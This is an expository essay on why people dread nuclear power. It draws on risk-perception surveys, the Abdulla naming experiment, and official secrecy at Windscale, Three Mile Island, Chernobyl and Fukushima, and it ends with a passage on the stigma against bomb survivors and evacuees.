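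Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016), in *What makes risk acceptable?*, repeated the 1978 study with 75 Americans in August 2013. On a scale where the least risky item scored 10, their participants gave nuclear power an average risk score of 64 and X-rays 20. Their average ratings on the nine scales show where the two differed:

| Scale, from 1 to 7 | Nuclear power | X-rays | Average of all 30 items |
|---|---|---|---|
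| Voluntary to involuntary | 5.1 | 3.9 | 2.9 |
| Immediate harm to delayed harm | 4.4 | 5.7 | 3.6 |
| Known to unknown, for those exposed | 3.6 | 3.9 | 3.0 |
| Known to unknown, for science | 2.5 | 2.3 | 2.4 |
| Uncontrollable to controllable | 2.2 | 3.5 | 4.3 |
| New to old | 3.7 | 4.9 | 5.3 |
| Kills one at a time to kills many at once | 6.0 | 2.0 | 3.2 |
| Calmly accepted to dreaded | 5.3 | 2.5 | 2.8 |
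| Certain not to be fatal to certain to be fatal | 5.7 | 3.2 | 4.2 |

A message about cancers that appear years later should affect the ratings for delay and lack of knowledge, but X-rays score about the same as nuclear power or higher on those scales. By far the largest gap, four points, is on whether the hazard kills many people at once, followed by the gaps on dread and fatality. A cancer caused by an X-ray is no less deadly than one caused by a reactor, so the gap on fatality presumably arose because people pictured a hospital appointment when they rated X-rays and an explosion when they rated nuclear power.

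Radon, a radioactive gas that seeps out of the ground into houses, is another example, with a larger death toll. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimates that it causes about 21,000 lung cancer deaths a year in the United States, mostly among smokers, and tells householders that there is no known safe level. Few official messages about radiation are closer to "no safe dose", yet the surveys that Slovic reviewed consistently found that people thought radon much less risky than nuclear power. He explains such differences partly by trust in whoever manages the hazard and by direct personal benefit. This fits X-rays well, since a patient usually trusts the doctor and wants the diagnosis. It fits radon less well, because nobody benefits from radon. People may fear it less because it is natural, there is no company to blame and it can't wipe out a town.

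Nobody can count the deaths from X-rays directly, so any annual toll has to be estimated with the linear no-threshold model. The experts who ranked X-rays seventh and nuclear power 20th were therefore probably the people who took the no-safe-dose arithmetic most seriously.

The "no safe dose" message applies equally to reactors, X-rays and radon, so it can't explain why people dread only reactors, but it could have made that dread worse. Someone who already distrusts reactors may take the message as confirmation while ignoring it at the dentist's. People also heard it more often about fallout and reactors, which made better headlines than dental X-rays. Rankings can't separate these possibilities. That would take an experiment in which some people received the message and others didn't.

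The geneticists' 1956 message may have fed dread because it warned of harm to descendants. In *Perceived Risk, Dread, and Benefits*, Gregory and Mendelsohn (1993) reanalysed 175 people's ratings of 84 hazards from Slovic's larger project to test which features of a hazard predicted its average dread rating. The strongest predictor was a threat to future generations, with a standardised coefficient of 0.57, against 0.21 for catastrophic potential and 0.05 for expected deaths. But the geneticists also warned about X-rays, so their message could not have produced the dread alone.

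Gregory and Mendelsohn concluded that expected deaths do not explain dread "at all", and that making a technology statistically safer may do little to reduce dread. This is a bit too strong, because when they checked their results by recoding the ratings more coarsely, expected deaths did predict dread, though much less strongly than expected deaths predicted perceived risk.

### Replications and objections

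Fox-Glassman and Weber's participants ranked the thirty items by risk in much the same order as the League members had in 1978, with a rank correlation of 0.83. Two factors again described the ratings, this time accounting for 84% of the variation. The dread factor's share of the variation had risen from 21% to 37%, while the unknown factor's had fallen from 59% to 47%.

Nuclear power, an outlier on both axes in 1978, had also moved by 2013. It ranked only tenth of thirty on unknown risk, perhaps because decades of familiarity had made it less mysterious, but it was still extreme on dread. Its score for killing many people at once did fall by about half a point. Fox-Glassman and Weber suggest this may be because time had passed since disasters like Chernobyl, but that explanation fits poorly with a survey taken only two years after Fukushima. They acknowledge that their sample was too small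 for a proper statistical comparison with 1978. It also came from an online labour market, whereas the 1978 sample came from a civic group in Oregon.

Sokołowska-Pohorille and Rey (2025), in *The taxonomy of risky activities and technologies*, surveyed a larger sample of 382 people about 24 activities, nine of them added to cover newer worries such as global warming and fake news. Every participant rated both risks and benefits, which let the researchers analyze individuals' ratings. Dread and unknown risk appeared again in the averaged data, but the individual ratings gave only modest support for the two factors.

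The most serious objection to the method comes from Lennart Sjöberg, a Swedish psychologist and persistent critic of the paradigm, who argued that averaging people's ratings makes the fit look much better than it is. He found that the standard factors explained only about a fifth of the variation in how risky individuals thought a hazard was. By contrast, dread and unknown risk explained 60% of the variation in average perceived risk in the 2013 replication.

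A made-up example shows how far averaging can go. Suppose the qualities of a hazard account for 20% of the variation in one person's ratings, and the other 80% is peculiar to that person. The personal part is then four times as large as the shared part. Averaging over 75 people shrinks the personal part 75-fold, and the shared part now accounts for

$$\frac{1}{1 + 4/75} \approx 95\%$$

of the variation. Nobody has become more predictable. The averages can explain why nuclear power frightens people in general more than bicycles do, but they are a poor guide to whether a particular neighbour of a power station is afraid of it.

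Averaging also cuts the sample to thirty, one data point per hazard, however many people take part. In 2013 the ratings for dread and fatality no longer predicted perceived risk once the other scales were taken into account, and hazards that people could control seemed riskier than those they couldn't. I wouldn't build a theory on that, because nine overlapping scales and only thirty hazards can produce strange coefficients.

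Chambers (2022), in *Understanding the relationship between the perception of risks and benefits*, accepted a plan for a larger study that addresses this weakness. The plan is a registered report, meaning that reviewers approve the design before anyone collects data. The researchers planned to recruit 1,000 Americans and ask about 18 items, 14 of them from the original thirty. In their *Reply to decision letter reviews*, they argue that comparing averages across so few items can detect only implausibly large effects, and that this may explain the mixed results of 1978 and 2016 on whether people see risky things as less beneficial. They therefore proposed to test that link within individuals. The plan contains no results, so it neither supports nor weakens the two-factor map.

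The factors also change with the hazard. *Public health crisis as a stress test* (2026) analysed American survey data on COVID-19, mpox and the vaccines for each. Catastrophe, dread and fatality always went together, as did the public's and scientists' lack of knowledge. But control and voluntariness formed a third factor in half of the cases. In 1978 both had belonged mainly to the unknown factor, but by 2013 control had shifted to dread and voluntariness was split between the two. Dread therefore seems to centre on many deaths, certain death and a gut reaction. Lack of control and lack of consent belong with it only for some hazards and in some studies.

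### An experiment with the names removed

Ratings show that people dread nuclear power, but not whether dread changes what they choose. Ahmed Abdulla, Parth Vaishnav and colleagues tried to measure this in a 2019 paper in Energy Policy. Dove and Clark explain in *Public's Dread of Nuclear Power Limits its Use* that the researchers asked more than 1,200 Americans to design an electricity supply that would cut carbon dioxide emissions. According to Pacific Standard's *A Majority of Americans Oppose Nuclear Power*, participants chose a mix of wind, solar, nuclear, natural gas, and coal with or without carbon capture for 2050. The mix had to meet all of the country's demand and halve the power sector's emissions.

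Half of the participants saw the name of each energy source along with its risks, and the other half saw only the risks. Both groups had the same figures, including the death toll of each technology's worst accident. Those who saw the names chose about 40% less nuclear power than those who didn't.

Pacific Standard also reports that the group that wasn't shown the names wanted a nuclear fleet about 40% larger than today's. This is a different comparison, but both figures can be right. If that group chose 1.4 times the current fleet, 40% less than that is $1.4 \times 0.6 = 0.84$, so people who knew they were choosing nuclear power would have wanted about 16% less of it than the country already has.

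Both groups had the same risk figures, so the gap came from naming the energy sources, not from ignorance of the figures. The experiment doesn't show that dread was the reason, because the word "nuclear" also brings to mind waste, weapons, high costs and companies that people may not trust. Some participants may have stopped believing the figures once they knew which technology the figures described. Others may have chosen more solar power, and therefore less nuclear, because they like solar and could now identify it. The experiment also didn't vary what people heard about small doses, so it can't show how much of the gap came from the no-safe-dose message.

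It also measured choices that cost the participants nothing. Axios' *How the nuclear "dread" zone handicaps public support* (2019) objected that huge costs, not public fears, were the main obstacle to new American reactors. Dread also doesn't prevent support from growing, because a person can dread a reactor accident and still want the electricity. Nuclear News' *America's voting public shows inertia on climate change* (2024) describes a survey in which more Americans than in 2013 called nuclear power a good way to generate electricity. Bisconti Research (2026) polled 1,016 Americans that May and found positive trends, though most people still held middling views.

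### Is dread an error?

Those who regard dread as an error can point to the expectation of 100,000 deaths in a disastrous year, a toll no reactor accident has come near. They can also point to the affect heuristic, the tendency to answer separate questions about a technology from a general feeling about it. *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial*, a replication of the best-known experiment on this heuristic, found a strong negative relationship between judgements of risk and benefit across three technologies.

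That pattern is a poor description of the world, since useful things such as cars and surgery are often dangerous. The effect has limits, though. In the two studies in *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial* (2021), stressing that a technology had few benefits did not make people think it riskier.

Dread can also cause deaths. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer estimated that about 1,500 Americans died on the roads in the year after the attacks of 11 September 2001 because they drove instead of flying. Indifference can do harm too, if families who would protest against a reactor never test their homes for radon.

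Slovic argued in 1987 that lay people sometimes lack information, but that their idea of risk includes legitimate concerns that experts leave out. Even ranking hazards by annual deaths involves a value judgment, because it counts only the number of people killed. It gives no weight to whether they agreed to the risk, shared in the benefits or all lived in the same town.

Catastrophe is the hardest of these to judge. Suppose one hazard kills exactly one person every year, and another has a 1-in-10,000 chance each year of killing 10,000 people. Both cause one expected death a year. A planner who wants to give extra weight to disasters might count an accident that kills $N$ people as $N^{1.2}$ instead of $N$. The steady hazard still scores 1, while the catastrophic one scores

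$$\frac{1}{10{,}000} \times 10{,}000^{1.2} \approx 6.3$$

This planner would let six people die in scattered accidents to prevent one expected death in a disaster, which would be hard to justify to the families of the six. But unlike scattered accidents, a disaster can overwhelm hospitals, empty towns and leave land unusable for decades. People who dread disasters may be counting these losses, which a death toll omits. If so, it would be better to add the losses to the calculation than to give deaths in a disaster extra weight.

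The public also had some reason to doubt the experts' probabilities. In January 1979, two months before the Three Mile Island accident, the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the Reactor Safety Study's executive summary because reviewers had concluded that the study greatly understated the uncertainty in its figures. The public's estimates of death tolls are also more plausible when delayed cancers are included. In 2006 the International Agency for Research on Cancer projected that Chernobyl would cause about 16,000 cancer deaths in Europe by 2065. That total rests largely on small doses, but if the linear model is right, it was not unreasonable for people to expect more than 10,000 deaths from a disaster.

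Much of this dispute arises because "dread" can mean either a preference about which risks a society should accept or a belief about how much danger a person is in. The preference may be reasonable even when the belief is false. A resident can fairly object that nobody consulted them before building a reactor nearby, and that the electricity goes elsewhere. These objections support giving residents a vote or compensation, or choosing a different site, but they don't change how dangerous a tenth of a millisievert is.

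People don't apply the preference consistently, either. Coal smoke also harms neighbours who never agreed to it, and it kills people every year, yet it evokes far less dread. This suggests that unfairness and lack of consent contribute less to dread than the image of a catastrophe does. Fear of a catastrophe is reasonable to the extent that one is likely, but most people can't check how likely it is. They have to rely on estimates from the companies that run reactors and the agencies that regulate them, and judge those estimates by whether these bodies have told them the truth before.

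## Secrecy, reassurance and the loss of public trust

An official dose estimate can only reassure people who trust whoever issued it. Trusting an institution here means relying on it to know what it is doing and to tell the truth. Eiser and White (2006), in *A Psychological Approach to Understanding how Trust is Built and Lost*, add that people also want it to care about their safety. An institution can have one of these qualities without another. Nuclear accidents since 1957 include cases where a competent company was dishonest and cases where an honest regulator did not understand what was happening inside a damaged reactor.

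### The asymmetry principle

In 1993 Slovic proposed that trust is easier to destroy than to create, which he called the asymmetry principle. His evidence was a survey in which 103 people judged how each of 45 imaginary news events, considered on its own, would change their trust in the managers of a nuclear plant. Some events came in pairs, such as good and poor record keeping. He later deposited the data as *Role of Trust in Risk Perception and Risk Management, April 1992* (1998).

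Slovic originally reported only the most extreme answers. Eiser and White describe a reanalysis of all the answers, on a scale from −7 to +7. On average, good news raised trust by 3.07 points and bad news lowered it by 4.73. Falsified records and a cover-up were among the most damaging events, but news that there was no evidence of the plant withholding information hardly raised trust.

Part of this asymmetry is just good reasoning. Suppose that in any year an honest company has a 1% chance of facing a credible accusation of lying, and a dishonest one has a 20% chance. Someone who is 80% sure that a company is honest (odds of 4 to 1) should be only about 17% sure after one such accusation:

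$$4 \times \frac{0.01}{0.20} = 0.2$$

Each year without an accusation then multiplies the odds by only $0.99/0.80$, because dishonest companies also avoid being caught in most years. It takes about fourteen such years to get back to 80%.

Later studies found that the asymmetry depends heavily on what people already think of an industry. When Eiser and Mathew White attributed the same twelve events to either a nuclear or a pharmaceutical company, bad news had more effect than good news for the nuclear company, but less for the pharmaceutical one. Cvetkovich, Siegrist and colleagues (2002) found that after both good and bad news, people who already distrusted an industry trusted it less than others did. Poortinga and Pidgeon (2004), in *Trust, the Asymmetry Principle, and the Role of Prior Beliefs*, found the usual asymmetry among 396 people asked about genetically modified food in Britain,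 but this technology was also unpopular.

It also matters whether the news is about a policy or a single event. In a second nuclear study by White and Eiser, good policies raised trust about as much as bad policies lowered it (1.69 against 1.68 on a shorter scale), but good events raised it by only 0.83 while bad events lowered it by 1.55. Real-world trust can also recover faster than the principle implies. According to *Trust in Biotechnology Risk Managers*, British trust in the people managing biotechnology fell between 1996 and 1999, during a run of bad news, but rose sharply by 2002.

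So the principle holds best for industries that people already suspect, and the nuclear industry was one of them.

### Windscale, 1957

On 10 October 1957 workers at Windscale, in north-west England, found uranium fuel burning in a reactor that made plutonium for British bombs. Radioactive iodine escaped and got into milk, which the authorities then banned across 500 square kilometres. An MP asked the prime minister, Harold Macmillan, why almost 24 hours had passed before anyone warned the public. According to Hansard (1957), the official record of Parliament, Macmillan replied that nobody had directly informed the public or the schools because radioactivity "in the air or on the ground" never approached a level that might put people at risk. He did not mention milk, the main route by which the iodine could reach children.

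Sir William Penney, who ran Britain's nuclear weapons programme, led an inquiry that reported within about two weeks. On 8 November Macmillan told the Commons that he wanted to give the country "the fullest possible information", as Hansard records, and then published a "less technical version" of Penney's report. He added that there was no evidence of significant harm to anyone. This was true, but a month after the fire it was too early for any evidence about cancer. When another MP asked for an independent committee in future, Macmillan replied that all the real experts worked for the Atomic Energy Authority, which ran Windscale.

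The government kept the full report secret until 1988. Richard Wakeford, then editor of the Journal of Radiological Protection, explains in Davies (2017), *Journal marks 60th anniversary of the first serious nuclear accidents*, that Macmillan feared the failings it identified would wreck talks with the United States on nuclear co-operation. According to *Windscale accident papers released* (1988), a news report catalogued by Learning on Screen, Macmillan ordered the rewriting because he had been warned that the original would damage confidence in the nuclear industry. Ministers maintained that the newly released papers contained nothing new about the fire's causes or effects (Hansard, 1988). If so, thirty years of secrecy had hidden very little about the fire, and learning of it gave people a reason to wonder what else the government had edited.

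The Soviet Union was far more secretive. Less than two weeks before Windscale, a tank of radioactive waste exploded at the Mayak weapons complex in the Urals. The authorities moved about 10,000 people and did not acknowledge the accident until 1989.

### Three Mile Island, 1979

The accident at Three Mile Island was mostly a failure of competence. A reactor lost cooling water early on 28 March 1979, and much of its core melted. The President's Commission on the accident found no systematic cover-up. On the first day, the company that ran the plant played the accident down despite substantial evidence that it was serious. Later that week, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission exaggerated the danger.

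Friday 30 March was the most confused day. Senior NRC staff recommended an evacuation based on fragmentary and partly wrong information. The NRC's chairman, Joseph Hendrie, then told Pennsylvania's governor that no evacuation was necessary. TMIA's *The Nuclear Accident at Three Mile Island*, an hour-by-hour account on a campaign group's website, says Hendrie instead suggested that people within five miles downwind stay indoors for half an hour. The governor extended this to everyone within ten miles. The state's own radiation experts said no precautions were needed. At about 12:30, again on Hendrie's recommendation, the governor advised pregnant women and preschool children within five miles to leave. Over the weekend, some NRC officials wrongly believed that a hydrogen bubble in the reactor might explode.

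The advice to leave applied to a few thousand people, but about 144,000 people living within 15 miles left. Most of them later said in an NRC survey that confusing information was one of their reasons. The average dose within ten miles was about 0.08 mSv, which adds a fatal cancer risk of about 1 in 250,000 under the linear model. But people who left on Friday couldn't have known the dose, and they left because of what might happen next at the reactor.

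The lack of preparation was partly deliberate. The NRC, and the Atomic Energy Commission before it, had given emergency planning a low priority, in part to avoid worrying the public about reactors. The NRC required an evacuation plan for only a two-mile radius, so during the accident officials had to improvise plans for ten- and twenty-mile radiuses.

After the Three Mile Island accident, losing trust in the managers of nuclear power did not automatically turn people against the technology. *Public opinion and nuclear power before and after Three Mile Island*, a review in the journal Resources of more than 40 polls, found that many people criticised how the accident was handled, and criticised the company most. In three early national polls, between 50% and 75% rejected the idea that it was a freak event. Yet support for nuclear power did not erode. *Risk cognition and the public* followed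 residents within 50 miles of the plant until 1982. Most thought public trust in government and utilities was still eroding, but they wanted nuclear plants to keep running with better safeguards.

### Chernobyl, 1986

At Chernobyl, secrecy directly caused radiation injuries. The reactor exploded at 1:23 a.m. on Saturday 26 April 1986. Officials soon knew that radiation levels in Pripyat, a town of nearly 50,000 people about three kilometres away, were far above normal. They told residents nothing, and children spent the day at school and playing outside. A government commission arrived that evening and decided to evacuate, but the buses did not leave until the following afternoon, about 36 hours after the explosion.

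The first public announcement, a few sentences long, came on Monday evening, after instruments at a Swedish nuclear plant had detected the fallout. Kyiv held its May Day parade as usual, and Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader, did not speak about the accident on television until 14 May. Meanwhile, many families kept giving their children milk containing radioactive iodine. By 2005 doctors had diagnosed more than 6,000 thyroid cancers among people exposed as children or teenagers, and UNSCEAR attributes a substantial share of them to that milk. A prompt warning would have prevented many of these cancers, and parents who concluded that officials would hide a serious danger from them were right.

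British officials lost trust in a different way, by being too confident. Fallout from Chernobyl fell on upland sheep farms, and government scientists expected restrictions on selling the animals to last only a few months, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *The human factor*, but the restrictions lasted 26 years. Nisbet's *The co-expertise experience of upland sheep farmers in the UK* describes the early response as bureaucratic and top-down, and says it made no use of what farmers knew about their land and flocks.

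Some of the affected farms in Cumbria were close to Windscale. The sociologist Brian Wynne interviewed farmers there for *Misunderstood misunderstanding* and found that many suspected the contamination dated from the 1957 fire and that Chernobyl was a convenient excuse. They were wrong about most of the new contamination, though scientists later acknowledged that some of the radioactive caesium in the hills predated Chernobyl. But the government had concealed some of the facts about the fire in 1957, so the farmers had reason to be suspicious.

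### Fukushima, 2011

For decades Japan's government and power companies assured residents near nuclear plants that a severe accident could not happen there. After 2011 the Japanese called this the "safety myth". The myth affected engineering as well as publicity. Official guidelines from 1990 said that reactor designers need not consider a long loss of all mains and backup power, because crews would soon restore power. In 2008 the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) calculated that a tsunami could reach 15.7 metres at its Fukushima Daiichi plant, whose defences were designed for about six. TEPCO asked for more research instead of building higher defences, and gave the regulator the figure on 7 March 2011, four days before the tsunami struck.

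In October 2012 TEPCO admitted it had worried that new safety measures would make people living nearby think the existing plant was unsafe. The company's earlier promise that there was no danger had made it awkward to improve safety.

Japan had a computer system called SPEEDI to forecast where radioactive material would travel after an accident. The power failure cut off data on how much was escaping, so operators entered a nominal release and calculated only its direction and spread. The government received these hourly forecasts from the first day and passed them to the US military on 14 March, but it did not publish the first map until 23 March, or most of the rest until late April and May. Thousands of people from the town of Namie had meanwhile fled north-west to the district of Tsushima, which lay under the main plume on 15 March.

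Two official inquiries disagreed about how much this mattered. The government's investigation concluded that the forecasts would have helped towns choose when and in which direction to evacuate. The parliamentary commission considered them too unreliable to guide the first evacuations. The commission may be right about the forecasts' accuracy, but residents of Namie still learned that foreign soldiers had received a warning while they had not.

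On 12 March 2011 a spokesman for the nuclear regulator, Koichiro Nakamura, told reporters that a reactor core was probably melting. His agency replaced him as spokesman the same day. TEPCO talked of "core damage" until May, when it acknowledged that three cores had melted. In 2016 it disclosed that its manual defined a meltdown as damage to more than 5% of the core, a level its data had shown by 14 March 2011. An outside panel then found that Masataka Shimizu, TEPCO's president at the time of the accident, had told staff not to use the word "meltdown". Naomi Hirose, TEPCO's president by 2016, apologised and called it a cover-up.

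**The schools dispute.** On 19 April 2011 the education ministry allowed schools in Fukushima to use their playgrounds normally if the dose rate was below 3.8 microsieverts (millionths of a sievert) an hour. It assumed that a child spends eight hours a day outdoors and sixteen indoors, where walls reduce the dose to 40%:

$$3.8 \times (8 + 0.4 \times 16) \times 365 \approx 20{,}000 \text{ microsieverts} = 20 \text{ mSv a year}$$

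The ICRP recommended that authorities choose a level between 1 and 20 mSv a year for people living in contaminated areas after an accident, and the ministry chose 20. On the linear model, a year at that level adds a fatal cancer risk of about 1 in 1,000, and probably more for children, who are more sensitive to radiation. The ministry expected actual doses to be much lower. But parents knew that the normal public limit was 1 mSv, and the government now seemed to be raising it twentyfold for their children because it had become hard to meet.

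Toshiso Kosako, a radiation safety expert at the University of Tokyo whom the prime minister had appointed as an adviser in March, announced his resignation on 29 April. He told reporters in tears that he could not accept such a dose for infants and primary school pupils, and that very few nuclear workers received as much in a year. He also accused the government of misusing SPEEDI. His objection was harder to dismiss because he did not oppose nuclear power and had testified for the government against atomic bomb survivors seeking recognition of their illnesses. After protests by parents, the ministry adopted a target of 1 mSv a year at school on 27 May and offered to pay for removing contaminated soil.

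**Yamashita's reassurances.** Fukushima Prefecture had appointed Shunichi Yamashita, a thyroid specialist from Nagasaki who had worked around Chernobyl, to advise residents. On 21 March he told an audience that radiation did not affect people who were smiling, only people who worried. He later said he had been trying to relieve their stress. He also said that dose rates under 100 microsieverts an hour were harmless, a figure the prefecture corrected to 10. He said no one needed to worry about a total dose below 100 mSv, treating the difficulty of detecting harm below that level as proof that there is none.

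That July, Yamashita became a vice-president of Fukushima Medical University and took charge of the prefecture's health survey. The survey asked residents about their movements after the accident so that researchers could estimate their radiation doses, but only about a quarter returned the questionnaire. Distrust may have been one reason, though long questionnaires often get low response rates.

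In its 2012 Trust Barometer, an annual international survey, the public relations firm Edelman reported that trust in Japan's government had fallen from 51% to 25% in a year, and trust in energy companies from 75% to 29%. The respondents were well-educated people who followed the news, and they may have been reacting to the whole disaster, including the tsunami.

*Lingering health-related anxiety about radiation among Fukushima residents* (Nakayama, Sato and colleagues, 2019) reports a survey of 861 people in the prefecture five years after the accident. Asked to choose up to three sources they trusted on radiation, 25% chose government ministries and 27% local government, compared with 51% for academic experts and 52% for international organisations. Because of the three-source limit, people who left out the ministries did not necessarily distrust them. No matching survey exists from before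 the accident.

### Did people fear the radiation or distrust the officials?

These cases suggest that people may have been afraid because officials had misled them, rather than because of the message that no dose is safe.

Suppose the government announces that a child has received 0.1 mSv, and the parents think there is a 10% chance that it is lying and the real dose is 50 mSv. Their expected dose is $0.9 \times 0.1 + 0.1 \times 50 \approx 5.1$ mSv, about fifty times the announced figure, and on the linear model the added risk rises from 1 in 200,000 to about 1 in 3,900. The parents would still have reason to worry if they believed that doses below 20 mSv were safe, since the real dose might be higher. Distrust can therefore produce fear even without the no-safe-dose message.

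Experiments support this. Sandman, Miller and colleagues (1993), in *Agency Communication, Community Outrage, and Perception of Risk*, gave people invented news stories about a local hazard. In two experiments, readers perceived more risk when the story described public meetings full of distrust and controversy, a difference that the risk information could not explain. In Nakayama and colleagues' survey, people who trusted ministries or local government were also less anxious about radiation. But the causation could run either way, because frightened people may stop trusting officials who tell them not to be frightened. Nakayama and colleagues also cite a study of British citizens in Japan during the accident, which found more anxiety among those who got information from Japanese government websites.

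Deception can't be the whole explanation either. Tobacco companies misled the public about cancer for decades, but people didn't come to dread cigarettes as much as reactors. Americans dreaded nuclear power before Three Mile Island, though the Atomic Energy Commission's reassurances about fallout had already given them some grounds for distrust. Eiser surveyed people about nuclear power shortly before Chernobyl and again afterwards, and found only a modest shift against it. Their earlier attitudes predicted their later ones well.

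In the schools dispute, the belief that no dose is safe and distrust of the ministry probably reinforced each other. The ministry's figure of 20 mSv might not have alarmed parents if they had believed in a threshold well above it, and they might have accepted that few children would receive a dose near that level if they had trusted the ministry.

An experiment could separate the effect of the "no safe dose" message from the effect of secrecy. Researchers would give everyone the same small dose estimate, tell half of them that any dose carries some risk, and tell a separately chosen half that the agency had once hidden an accident. If fear rose only among people who heard about the cover-up, the message would not be the cause. If it rose most among people who heard both, each would have strengthened the other's effect.

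TEPCO's 2016 admission about the word "meltdown" also offered a natural test of whether learning of dishonesty makes people more afraid of radiation, because it didn't change anyone's dose. Nakayama and colleagues sent out their questionnaires two months later. If they had also asked the same questions a few months earlier, before the admission, they could have compared the answers to see whether the news increased fear.

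Without such evidence, it is hard to choose between the explanations, as the treated water that TEPCO began releasing into the Pacific in August 2023 shows. The water contains about 1,500 becquerels per litre of tritium, a weakly radioactive form of hydrogen. That is a fortieth of Japan's limit and about a seventh of the World Health Organization's guideline for drinking water. Mc Laughlin suggests that staying so far below the limit may have increased anxiety by implying that the limit itself was unsafe. But the government and TEPCO had promised Fukushima's fishing co-operatives in 2015 that they would not dispose of the water without the understanding of those affected, and the co-operatives still opposed the release when it began. People who objected could have been reacting to excessive caution about low doses or to the way this promise was handled.

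### Efforts to rebuild trust

After the accident many residents measured radiation themselves. Safecast volunteers built Geiger counters, drove them around Japan and published the readings online, where anyone could compare them with official figures. Local governments handed out personal dosimeters, which measure the dose a person receives instead of estimating it from a map. In one project, high-school students in Fukushima, other parts of Japan, France, Poland and Belarus wore the same type of electronic dosimeter for two weeks. Students in Fukushima had typical doses of roughly 0.6 to 1 mSv a year, similar to those of the other students.

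Such readings are much harder to dismiss than a ministry's assurance, but there is little evidence that they calmed people. In Nakayama and colleagues' survey, people who had used a personal dosimeter were slightly more anxious than those who hadn't, scoring 2.73 against 2.44 on a five-point scale. The dosimeters probably didn't cause the difference, because worried people were more likely to want one and the most contaminated towns were more likely to supply them. Testing whether dosimeters affect anxiety would require handing them out at random.

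Independent measurement can also lose people's trust. The city of Date gave its residents dosimeters, and two researchers used the results in papers published in 2016 and 2017. It later emerged that the city had supplied data from many people who had not consented, and that one paper had understated lifetime doses by a factor of three. The journal retracted both papers.

From November 2011 the ICRP helped organise a series of dialogues in which residents, local officials and foreign experts, including people who had lived with contamination from Chernobyl, discussed practical questions such as what to eat and whether to return. In the village of Suetsugi, residents measured their own food, land and doses and went over the results with scientists. Participants often described the meetings as valuable, but the groups were small and self-selected. Nisbet describes a similar collaboration in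 Britain between sheep farmers, local officials and independent scientists, which took many years to develop.

Most of these projects gave residents information but little power. In Slovic's survey, the good news that raised trust most was that a local board could shut the plant down. Niigata, another Japanese prefecture, had something close to this power, because TEPCO needed its governor's consent to restart the Kashiwazaki-Kariwa plant there. Niigata's inquiry into the Fukushima accident repeatedly questioned the delay in announcing the meltdowns, which led TEPCO to disclose in 2016 what was in its own manual.

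## Stigma against exposed people, places and products

Pupils in Yokohama called a classmate from Fukushima a germ. Distrust of officials can explain why parents doubted a dose estimate, but not why these pupils treated the boy himself as a source of danger. Their behaviour is an example of stigma, a lasting mark of danger or contamination that makes others shun a person, place or product. Slovic, Layman and colleagues note in *Perceived Risk, Stigma, and Potential Economic Impacts* that the ancient Greeks used the word for brands that identified slaves and criminals.

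People can act on a stigma without feeling any fear. A shopkeeper may stop stocking Fukushima peaches only because he thinks his customers won't buy them.

Rational avoidance, unlike stigma, depends on the dose. In July 2011 Japanese inspectors found that shops had sold beef with more radioactive caesium than the law allowed, from cattle that had eaten contaminated straw. That October Fukushima's governor declared the year's rice safe, but within weeks tests found some above the limit. People who avoided Fukushima food that year were being careful. Those who still avoid it after years of clean tests, simply because of where it comes from, are acting on a stigma, though the distinction is less clear when they distrust the tests.

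### How a small event can have large costs

Experts have long puzzled over why accidents they consider minor sometimes have enormous consequences. Kasperson, Renn and colleagues (1988) proposed an explanation in *The Social Amplification of Risk*. They based it on communications theory, in which every relay in a chain strengthens some signals and weakens others.

The process starts with an event, such as a leak or an accident. Most people hear about it second-hand, through "amplification stations", which include scientists, government agencies, journalists, campaigners and friends. Each station filters and interprets the information, then passes on a new version. Heavy coverage can increase fear even when it is balanced. Drama, public disputes between experts and words with frightening associations can also increase it.

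People then work out what the event means, which Kasperson and colleagues call its signal value. A train crash that kills many people may cause little alarm beyond their families and friends, because people understand trains. A small reactor accident may cause much more alarm if people take it as evidence that nobody really controls reactors. Reassurance can also backfire. When regulators say that a contaminant in the water is a very low risk compared with others, residents may conclude that the regulators don't care about the people it will harm.

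Finally, people act on their conclusions by refusing to buy a product, suing, protesting or demanding new rules, and other people react to the effects. Kasperson and colleagues compare this to ripples from a stone dropped in a pond. When Switzerland destroyed 200 tons of Vacherin Mont d'Or cheese because of bacteria, rival French cheesemakers were pleased at first, but then worldwide consumption of the cheese fell by over 25%, regardless of who made it.

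Their main example is Three Mile Island, which Slovic had also used in his 1987 article. The radiation released there probably killed nobody, yet few accidents in American history have cost society so much. It devastated the company that owned the plant and led to stricter regulation, reduced operation of reactors worldwide and greater public opposition. Some of these effects may have increased the physical danger, because plants elsewhere shut down and restarted more often for safety checks, and those are the riskiest stages of running a reactor.

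Overreaction explains only part of these costs. The accident wrecked a reactor, and the clean-up took until 1993 and cost about a billion dollars. Investigators found weaknesses in operator training and control-room design that other plants shared, so some of the new regulation was sensible. American utilities had also been cancelling reactors for several years before the accident, as growth in electricity demand slowed and construction costs rose.

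The framework describes such cases afterwards better than it predicts them, and Kasperson and colleagues called it "fledgling". They also deny that there is a "true" risk which society distorts. This is awkward for a theory of amplification, because nobody can tell whether a signal has grown without knowing how strong it was at the start. For radiation, however, the dose provides a rough baseline for comparing the cases below.

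### Survivors, evacuees and their children

Survivors of the atomic bombs (*hibakusha*) faced stigma for decades. Some employers turned them away, expecting them to tire easily or fall ill. Families broke off engagements because they feared the couple would have sick or deformed children. From 1957 the government issued health books that entitled survivors to medical care, but some never applied because the book would identify them as survivors and might spoil their children's chances of marrying. In Masuji Ibuse's novel *Black Rain* (1966), a man copies out wartime diaries to convince a matchmaker that his niece is healthy. It is hard to say how many survivors lost a job or a marriage this way, because some avoided rejection by hiding their past.

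The fear about children had some scientific basis, since geneticists in the 1950s expected any dose to cause harmful mutations. From 1948, American and Japanese researchers examined about 77,000 newborn babies in Hiroshima and Nagasaki and found no clear increase in birth defects or stillbirths among those whose parents had been near the bombs. In 2015, Grant and colleagues reported in The Lancet Oncology on 75,327 children born after the bombings and followed for up to 62 years. Those whose parents had received higher doses were no more likely to have died of cancer or other diseases. A 2021 reanalysis of the newborn data found somewhat more malformations and early deaths at higher parental doses, but most estimates were not statistically significant.

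Some children exposed to high doses of radiation in the womb when the bombs fell had small heads and intellectual disabilities as a result. These were direct injuries, but a family considering a marriage might easily have mistaken them for inherited ones.

The ICRP still assumes a small inherited risk as a precaution, of about 0.2% per sievert. For a parent who has received 1 mSv, that is

$$0.002 \times 0.001 = 2 \times 10^{-6}$$

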